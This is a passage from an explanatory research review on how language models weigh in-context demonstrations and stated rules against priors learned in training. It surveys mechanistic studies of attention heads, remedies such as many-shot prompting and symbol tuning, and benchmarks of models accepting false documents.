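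Copying would explain this result. When the model continues a walk, the current token is the last word of the walk, and an induction head can look up what followed that word earlier. After the delay, the current token is a formatting token, so looking up what followed it earlier is useless. If so, the map in the representations might be partly an unneeded by-product.

The second test required the model to apply a new rule to the map. After the walk, the model saw examples that paired each word with, for example, the word two places below it, and had to complete a new pair. All four models did badly, with best results of about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid with rules of one or two steps.

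Even those scores may depend little on the map. For the one-step rule, picking any word that had appeared next to the given one would be right 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, a model could guess by elimination. Only eight pairs in a 4-by-4 grid fit the rule, and each of the 16 words belongs to exactly one of them. Six example pairs use 12 words and the question uses another, so a guess among the remaining three would also be right a third of the time.

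The models could learn the rules. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word with its coordinates, scores were usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. They also found that the models' representations of words matched the grid less closely in the example pairs than during the walk, so the models had not fully carried the new positions forward. This finding is a correlation, but if an intervention restored the positions and raised accuracy, it would show that their loss caused the errors.

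Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were at or near perfect accuracy when the prompt gave the coordinates, so they could apply the rules. Most of the four could also name a valid next word after the delay. The failure was therefore narrower than in the open models, and appeared when a model had to work out a two-dimensional arrangement and then apply a rule to it.

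A grid is also harder than a line for a reason unrelated to hidden representations. A walk shows which words are neighbours but not how the layout is oriented. A square grid has eight possible orientations, counting reflections, while a line has only two. The model has to infer the orientation from the examples unless it is given a list of coordinates, which fixes the orientation in advance.

Nobody outside Google can inspect the Gemini models' hidden representations, so Lepori and colleagues asked the models to describe the structure behind a walk. A description counted as correct if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put words in the wrong places. The models did well but not perfectly. In a separate test, telling them the size of the grid and the kind of rule to expect improved their scores, but not to 100%.

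Written reasoning had inconsistent effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse on both tests when it could write only 128 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning at all, especially when it had to name the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that in those cases Flash relied on its hidden representations instead of faulty written steps. All four models now have successors, and these results don't show how well the newer models would do.

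### A task carried by a few heads

Research on function vectors examines how a network learns from demonstrations which task to perform, rather than what it learns about individual words, as in the graph experiments. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, located the attention heads that carry information about the task in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

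Researchers first recorded each attention head's average output on prompts with correct demonstrations of a task, such as giving the capitals of countries. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so they no longer matched the questions, and inserted one head's stored output at a time. They measured a head's effect by how much its stored output raised the probability of the correct answer. The ten heads with the largest effects were mostly in the early and middle layers.

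A function vector combines the outputs of certain attention heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) explains that researchers can add this vector to the network's computations to reproduce the effect the demonstrations would have had. This intervention is evidence that demonstrations can act through a compact signal for the whole task.

For familiar tasks, a function vector may only select an ability the model already has, as the Bayesian account would suggest. Function vectors therefore explain less about tasks that conflict with training, where the model must also suppress its usual answer.

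### A remembered fact against a stated one

Ortu, Jin and colleagues studied such a conflict in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), using prompts that contain a false statement and then begin to repeat it. One prompt reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" from training or copy "Google" from the prompt. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, favored the answer in the prompt in 96% of 10,000 cases. Pythia 6.9B did so in about 70%.

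Ortu and colleagues then measured how each part of the network changed the scores of the two answers. Attention heads contributed more than feed-forward blocks, and the competition took place mainly in the later layers. Two of GPT-2's heads did the most to favour "Apple". They attended to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple".

The researchers tested this by multiplying these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which altered only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values. GPT-2 then favored the recalled fact over the false answer in 50% of cases instead of 4%, which shows that these heads can change the outcome. A similar change to three heads in Pythia raised this share from 30% to 50%.

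Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that GPT-2 ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts when the false statement was absent. The test data was supposed to include only items that GPT-2 could answer correctly. After they removed the faulty items, most of the findings held for GPT-2 and Pythia.

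The findings held less well for Llama 3.1 8B, where contributions were spread over more heads. Changing the most influential heads raised the share of recalled facts only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether Llama lacks specialised heads or their method failed to find them.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the intervention. In GPT-2, replacing the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") raised the share of recalled facts from 5% to almost 50%, without changing any head. This suggests that the original prompts mainly measured a tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way, by copying "Google", rather than an understanding that the prompt had redefined a fact.

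The subject of the sentence also mattered. Over half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and many product names in them contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Changing the two heads made the recalled fact more common than the false answer in these two categories and in one on the internet and telecoms, but the false answer remained more common in all the others.

Later studies also cast doubt on the idea that some heads always handle memory and others always handle context. *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026) describes work in which the heads swapped roles when the conflict changed slightly, which made intervening on a single head unreliable. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) looked for a general circuit that resolves conflicts between two answers a model learned in training. Intervening on the best candidate heads had only a modest effect, and the paper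 suggests that separate circuits produce the answers and the stronger signal determines the output. That study didn't test conflicts between a prompt and training, so it is only indirect evidence here.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) finds that when models could give either the answer they recall or a contradictory one stated in the prompt, they follow the prompt less often for better-known subjects. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a subject's popularity was associated with 31% to 40% lower odds of following the prompt. A contest between signals of different strengths would fit this pattern, but a correlation in the models' answers doesn't identify what happens in the network.

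### Correcting the usual sum

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a conflict between learned priors and demonstrations in which the model cannot copy the new answer from the prompt. Their prompts contained sums with answers one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". A model that keeps to ordinary arithmetic answers 6, and one that learns from the demonstrations answers 7. All six models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, gave the off-by-one answer more often as demonstrations were added. With eight demonstrations, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 gave it almost every time.

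Ye and colleagues then traced the extra 1 through Gemma 2 9B. They propose that the early layers compute the ordinary sum, even within the demonstrations. When a demonstrated answer differs from that sum, one group of attention heads registers the difference. At the final equals sign, a second group attends to the demonstrated answers, retrieves the difference and adds it to the ordinary result. The mechanism resembles an induction head, but it copies an operation instead of a token.

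The best evidence for this is an ablation of six heads in the second group. Ye and colleagues replaced their outputs with those the same heads produced on a prompt of ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads made little difference. The network had therefore kept ordinary addition and relied on the heads in the second group to correct its answer.

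Each head supplied only part of the correction. One raised the score of the number that was one higher than the usual answer, while another lowered the score of the usual answer. To check that the heads carried "add 1", the researchers added the heads' outputs to a prompt that only asked the model to repeat a number. Together, the outputs of nine heads favoured the next number up.

The same six heads contributed to other tasks that shift a familiar answer, including a cipher with a shift of 2 and addition in base 8. In base 8, the correction varies from sum to sum. Sometimes the base-10 answer is already right, sometimes only the last digit must change, and sometimes both digits must. Ye and colleagues prompted Gemma with 32 worked sums followed by a test sum, using 100 prompts of each type.

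| Example in base 8 | Base-10 answer | Correct answer | Prompts where Gemma kept both base-10 digits | Prompts where it treated both digits correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93 | 93 |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 83 | 14 |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 68 | 16 |

Most of the errors in the last two rows were intrusions from base 10. The model kept the base-10 digits in every case when the six heads were ablated. In this model, at least, base-8 errors came mostly from failing to correct the usual base-10 sum, rather than from slips in an unfamiliar procedure. But the prompts contained only worked sums, so the model had to infer the rule. Wu and colleagues stated the base in their counterfactual tests, so the errors there could have had a different mix of causes.

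Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, though the signals in Mistral were weaker. They acknowledge that these heads do not fully explain the model's behaviour, and they make no claim about rules that do more than shift an answer. It is also still a hypothesis that the model first computes the ordinary sum and then corrects it, because the ablation tested only the correction.

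### The gap to frontier models

The interventions by Ortu, Dotsinski, Ye, Kowalyshyn and their colleagues all used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Lepori and colleagues read the hidden representations of a 27-billion-parameter model but did not alter them. The more recent *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) repeats the graph-tracing task on networks with only 360 million to 3 billion parameters.

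The effect was weak in Llama 3.1 8B, so particular heads may not play the same part in a frontier model. The experiments on facts and sums also examine only how a network chooses a single next token, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. It could recall the familiar answer at one step and reject it later, or write down the new rule and then stop applying it. To find the cause of an error, researchers would have to trace the competition between the familiar answer and the new rule across the whole text, and only the developers of the leading commercial models have the access to do that for those models.

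## What makes models follow the new framing, and what it costs

The simplest remedies for a strong prior add something to the prompt, such as more examples, a warning, or a more formal statement of the rules. Anyone can make these changes, but only the developers of a commercial model can retrain it to depend more on its prompt. Any of these remedies could also make a model more likely to follow a prompt that is wrong.

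### More examples

The odds formula implies that a long enough prompt should overcome any prior above zero if its examples fit the new task better than the familiar one. The flipped-label tests described earlier mostly used 32 examples or fewer. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) used hundreds or thousands, and reported that these prompts could override pretraining biases that short prompts did not.

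If later examples count for less, raising the model's confidence takes a much longer prompt. In the earlier case of a 1% prior and evidence that grows with the square root of the number of examples, the model needed 22 examples to pass 50%. Reaching 99% would take twice as much evidence, and so about four times as many examples (85). The model has to process all of them before it answers.

Someone must also write the examples, with correct answers. This is easy for film reviews with swapped labels, but a person asking about one altered riddle or one rule in a new manual usually has no examples to give.

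### Telling a model not to use what it remembers

A prompt can warn a model without giving it examples. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a long prompt for their altered puzzles that told the model to read the problem twice and list the given information, solve it step by step, and then check its answer against the original question. The prompt banned memorised solutions, outside knowledge, unstated assumptions and "standard" interpretations. If something was missing, the model could reply that it couldn't solve the problem. As they describe it, the prompt did not tell the model that the puzzle had been altered.

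| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

Each of the five open models solved 7 to 15 more of the 149 puzzles, but the best still failed 44%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also mention a gain of about 10% for commercial models, without a breakdown by model.

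The prompt changed several things at once, so it's hard to tell which of them helped. The researchers also refined its wording on benchmark problems, so it may suit these puzzles better than others. They report gains only for the altered puzzles, which leaves open whether banning remembered solutions lowers accuracy on the classic versions, where those solutions are right. More direct statements, such as when Yan and Jang and their colleagues told models that a problem contained no errors, also closed only part of the gap.

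### Rules written as code

Xu and colleagues tried writing the rules of *Baba Is You* as code. In ordinary prose, "wall" suggests an obstacle, but a name in a program stands only for the value the programmer assigned to it, so using code might weaken the prior's influence.

They used the same 45 situations and the same score as in their test of prose rules. A negative score again means that the model favoured the usual association.

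| Model | Rules in prose | Rules as code |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | −0.18 | 0.29 |

Code raised the scores of the largest model in each family but lowered those of the smallest Pythia and Qwen models. The code still paired "Wall" with "You", so the gains did not come from removing the familiar words. They may have come from training data in which programs do exactly what their definitions state, which could make a model more likely to take an odd definition literally when it is written as code.

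In actual play, Xu and colleagues compared models that listed their moves directly with models that wrote a Python script to solve the level.

| Model | Familiar rules, moves | Familiar rules, script | Contradictory rules, moves | Contradictory rules, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3% | 62.2% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.6% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8% | 40.0% | 13.3% | 31.1% |
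| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% | 68.9% | 13.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 62.2% | 71.1% | 13.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.9% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 6.7% |

Scripts raised Claude's and Gemini's success rates by 18 points on the contradictory levels and about 10 on the familiar ones, as we would expect if scripts worked mainly by keeping associations out. But Qwen gained 49 points on the familiar levels and 47 on the contradictory ones, and Llama and DeepSeek also gained more on the familiar ones. A script can try out many moves, which helps on any level. Even with scripts, Claude's and Gemini's success rates fell by more than half when the rules contradicted the usual meanings.

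### Training on labels that mean nothing

A developer can also remove the familiar cue during training, so that the model learns to use other information. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) did this in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* with Google's Flan-PaLM models, which instruction tuning had made worse at following flipped labels. They took 22 labelled datasets, removed the instructions, and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, strings of letters or unrelated words, drawn from a set of about 30,000. A model given reviews labelled only "foo" and "bar" can't rely on what the labels mean, so it has to work out the rule from the demonstrations.

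Symbol tuning made the models rely less on the ordinary meanings of labels, but it did not make them follow flipped labels reliably. The training included no flipped labels, yet it raised average accuracy on them by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 34.0 points for the 540-billion-parameter one. Because the models had started far below the level of guessing, these gains only brought their average up to about that level, though they did much better than guessing on a few datasets.

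To look for side effects, Wei and colleagues tested the models on eleven other datasets, where guessing would score 42.4% on average.

| Prompt | 8 billion, before | 8 billion, after | 540 billion, before | 540 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels, with instructions | 63.9% | 57.6% | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Ordinary labels, no instructions | 61.6% | 54.3% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Arbitrary labels, with instructions | 42.4% | 58.2% | 70.7% | 80.0% |
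| Arbitrary labels, no instructions | 44.2% | 52.8% | 58.1% | 63.6% |

The small model improved with arbitrary labels but got worse with ordinary ones, as one would expect if the training simply weakened its prior. The largest model improved in all four conditions, so it could apparently still use its prior when the labels made sense. Both models also got better at working out simple list operations, such as removing the last item, from four examples, though the training contained no such tasks. The small model gained 18.2 points and the largest gained 3.6.

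Xu and colleagues used a related method for *Baba Is You*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 600 paired examples to write a program that simulates a level. The two examples in each pair had the same map, but their rules contradicted each other. For instance, walls might block the player in one example but not in the other.

The pairing penalizes a model for ignoring the rules. Suppose a model looks only at the map, and gives the first program probability p and the second 1 − p. The training penalty, which counts the second example double, is then −ln p − 2 ln(1 − p). Its minimum is 1.91, at p = 1/3. A model that reads the rules can give the right program a probability near 1 each time, which brings the penalty close to zero.

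After paired training, the model wrote programs that a standard search method used to choose moves. This combination solved 93.3% of the levels with familiar rules and 75.6% of those with contradictory rules, compared with 88.9% and 60.0% after ordinary training on the same task. Paired training therefore added about 4 points where the prior was right and 16 where it was wrong, making it the best-targeted remedy in the study. But the training examples came from the same benchmark as the test, and contradictory pairs are easy to generate only for things like puzzles. It would be harder to produce thousands of realistic manuals that differ in one rule, along with the correct response to each.

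### A network that starts without a language

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, went much further and trained a network of 300 million parameters on no real text. Each training sequence came from a new random system of 8 to 32 linked numbers. A random equation updated each number from the values of a few others, with a little noise. At every step, the first eight numbers determined the eight bits of one byte, the unit in which computers store text. Some numbers changed only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which created patterns over long stretches.

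The network received only the bytes, and no system appeared twice, so memorising a system was useless. The network could predict the next byte only by inferring the current system from the bytes so far. Raventós and colleagues had found that small networks learn a broader prior when their training tasks are varied, and here the variety was unlimited.

The researchers then gave the network Wikipedia text in six languages, with its parameters fixed, and scored its predictions in bits per byte. A network that treats all 256 byte values as equally likely scores 8, and one that narrows the next byte to four equally likely values scores 2. After one million bytes, the network scored between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. It also compressed source code, proteins, DNA, molecules, music and speech better than the standard methods gzip and PPMd, though on DNA it only just beat a simple count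 of which byte follows which.

A broad prior slows adaptation. An ideal Bayesian predictor that assigns the true source a prior probability p needs at most log₂(1/p) more bits in total than a predictor that uses the true source from the start. If p is 2^−10,000, the difference is at most 10,000 bits. That is at most a hundredth of a bit per byte over a million bytes, which hardly matters, but it could be a whole bit per byte over the first 10,000. A prior concentrated on English gives English a far higher probability, so the predictor does well on English almost at once, but the prior must give less probability to everything else.

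The network's results show how large this loss can be. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that even after one million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, its predictions fall short of those of modern language models. After 8,192 worked examples of choosing the larger of two three-digit numbers, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. These results test only prediction and simple comparison, so they don't show that the network could follow an instruction or use what it reads to answer a question.

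The prior also depends partly on language, because the researchers chose the training settings by how well the network transferred to real text. They propose training a conventional model on a mixture of real text and synthetic sequences, which would show whether a model can gain some of this flexibility and still understand a short English prompt.

### When the prompt is wrong

Counterfactual tasks and false documents both give a model a statement that contradicts what it learned in training. Whether the model should follow that statement depends on what the user wants. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, point out that an earlier benchmark, FaithEval, rewards models for following a passage that contradicts the facts, while their own counts this as an error. A remedy that raises scores on the first kind of test could therefore lower them on the second.

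*ClashEval* (2024) was an early attempt to test both whether false passages override a model's right answers and whether true passages correct its wrong ones. According to Lai and Huang, it related a model's choice to how much the passage was changed and to the model's confidence in its own answer.

False text can reduce accuracy more than true text improves it. In *HealthContradict* (2025), a test of biomedical questions, the medical model Meditron3-8B answered 82.4% correctly without a document, 91.1% with a correct document and 60.8% with an incorrect one. The loss was larger than the gain only because the model started with far more right answers than wrong ones. Proportionally, the correct document had the bigger effect, with a net gain of about half of the wrong answers against a net loss of about a quarter of the right ones.

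### One dial and two errors

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, studied a way to turn a model's trust in a document up or down. At each token, they compute the model's probabilities once without the document and once with it, and combine them. For any two candidate answers,

log-odds = (1 − τ) × (log-odds without the document) + τ × (log-odds with it)

At τ = 0 the document has no influence, and at τ = 1 it has its usual influence. Values above 1 exaggerate that influence, as several earlier methods did on the assumption that documents are reliable.

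Suppose a model's prior favours the wrong answer by 2 units of log-odds, and a true document favours the right one by 3. With weight τ on the document and 1 − τ on the prior, the log-odds of the right answer are −2(1 − τ) + 3τ = 5τ − 2, so the model answers correctly only if τ is above 0.4. On another question, the prior favours the right answer by 2 and a false document favours the wrong one by 3. The log-odds of the right answer are then 2 − 5τ, so the model answers correctly only if τ is below 0.4. No value of τ works for both questions, because the prior and the document each have the same strength in both cases. The cases differ only in whether the document is true, which the formula doesn't include.

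Jiang and colleagues measured both errors on questions chosen separately for each model. They paired questions the model got wrong by itself with a true document, and questions it got right with a false one. The error rates for Mistral 7B were as follows.

| τ | Errors with a true document | Errors with a false document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 84% |
| 1 | 9% | 95% |

The 28% can't come from the false document, which has no influence at τ = 0. The scoring required an exact match, so some of these answers were probably right but worded differently. The other figures in that column may include such cases too.

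The best setting of τ depends on how often the documents are false. When Mistral and a document disagree and one of them is right, Mistral would make fewer errors at τ = 1 than at τ = 0 unless the document is false more than about 58% of the time. A developer whose documents are mostly reliable should therefore have the model follow them, even though it will then be wrong nearly every time a document is false.

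Adjusting τ to the evidence can work better than using any fixed value. Jiang and colleagues compared the model's highest probability for any token with and without the document. If the document made the model more confident, they raised τ above 1, and otherwise they lowered it. For Mistral, errors with false documents fell from 95% to 78%, while errors with true ones rose only from 9% to 12%. For Llama 3 8B, both kinds of error fell. But with false documents, all four models still made errors in at least two thirds of cases. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to truth, since a well-written falsehood can increase it. And the method requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

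### Asking a model to check the document

Lai and Huang measured both errors in larger models, using instructions instead of a dial. They wrote a true and a false news passage for each of 3,629 questions about recent events. The table covers the 1,827 questions about events from before the models' training data ended. In the ordinary prompt, they instructed the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed. In the checking prompt, they instructed it to decide first whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then to base its answer mainly on the passage.

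| Model | Accepted the false answer, ordinary prompt | Accepted the false answer, checking prompt | Failed with a true passage, ordinary prompt | Failed with a true passage, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 7.7% | 37.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 14.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 15.8% | 34.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 17.1% | 35.0% |
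| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 22.6% | 44.1% |

The checking prompt increased both errors in every model. A coherent false passage can pass a check for coherence, and the model then answers from it because it was instructed to treat the passage as the main source. With true passages, the main loss came from models declining to answer. So despite the trade-off, a loss on one side doesn't always bring a gain on the other.

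The failure rate with true passages is only a rough measure of how often models reject a correction, because it includes questions the models could answer unaided. GPT-5.1 couldn't answer 403 of the questions unaided. If all its failures under the ordinary prompt were on those 403, its failure rate on them would be about 35%, compared with 7.7% across all the questions.

Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. Compared with the ordinary prompt, it reduced acceptance of false answers in all five models and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point. Lai and Huang also report that GPT-5.1 answered 552 questions correctly under the ordinary prompt but not under the checking prompt, and that the warning prompt restored 546 of those answers. On these questions, the warning prompt therefore did no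 better than the ordinary one.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the answers. No person checked the grades, though GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of a sample of them. The falsehoods here, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues, came from documents. These rates may not apply to users' mistaken claims, even though those also reach the model as text in the prompt, because post-training may teach a model to treat users and documents differently.

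This kind of warning, which tells a model to put its own knowledge first, also helps less when the model knows nothing about an event, because it has little to check a false report against. On events from after its training data ended, GPT-5.1 accepted 92.0% of false answers under the ordinary prompt, more than twice its rate on earlier events. With o4-mini, on half of these newer questions, the warning reduced acceptance from 82.3% to 75.2% but also lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.
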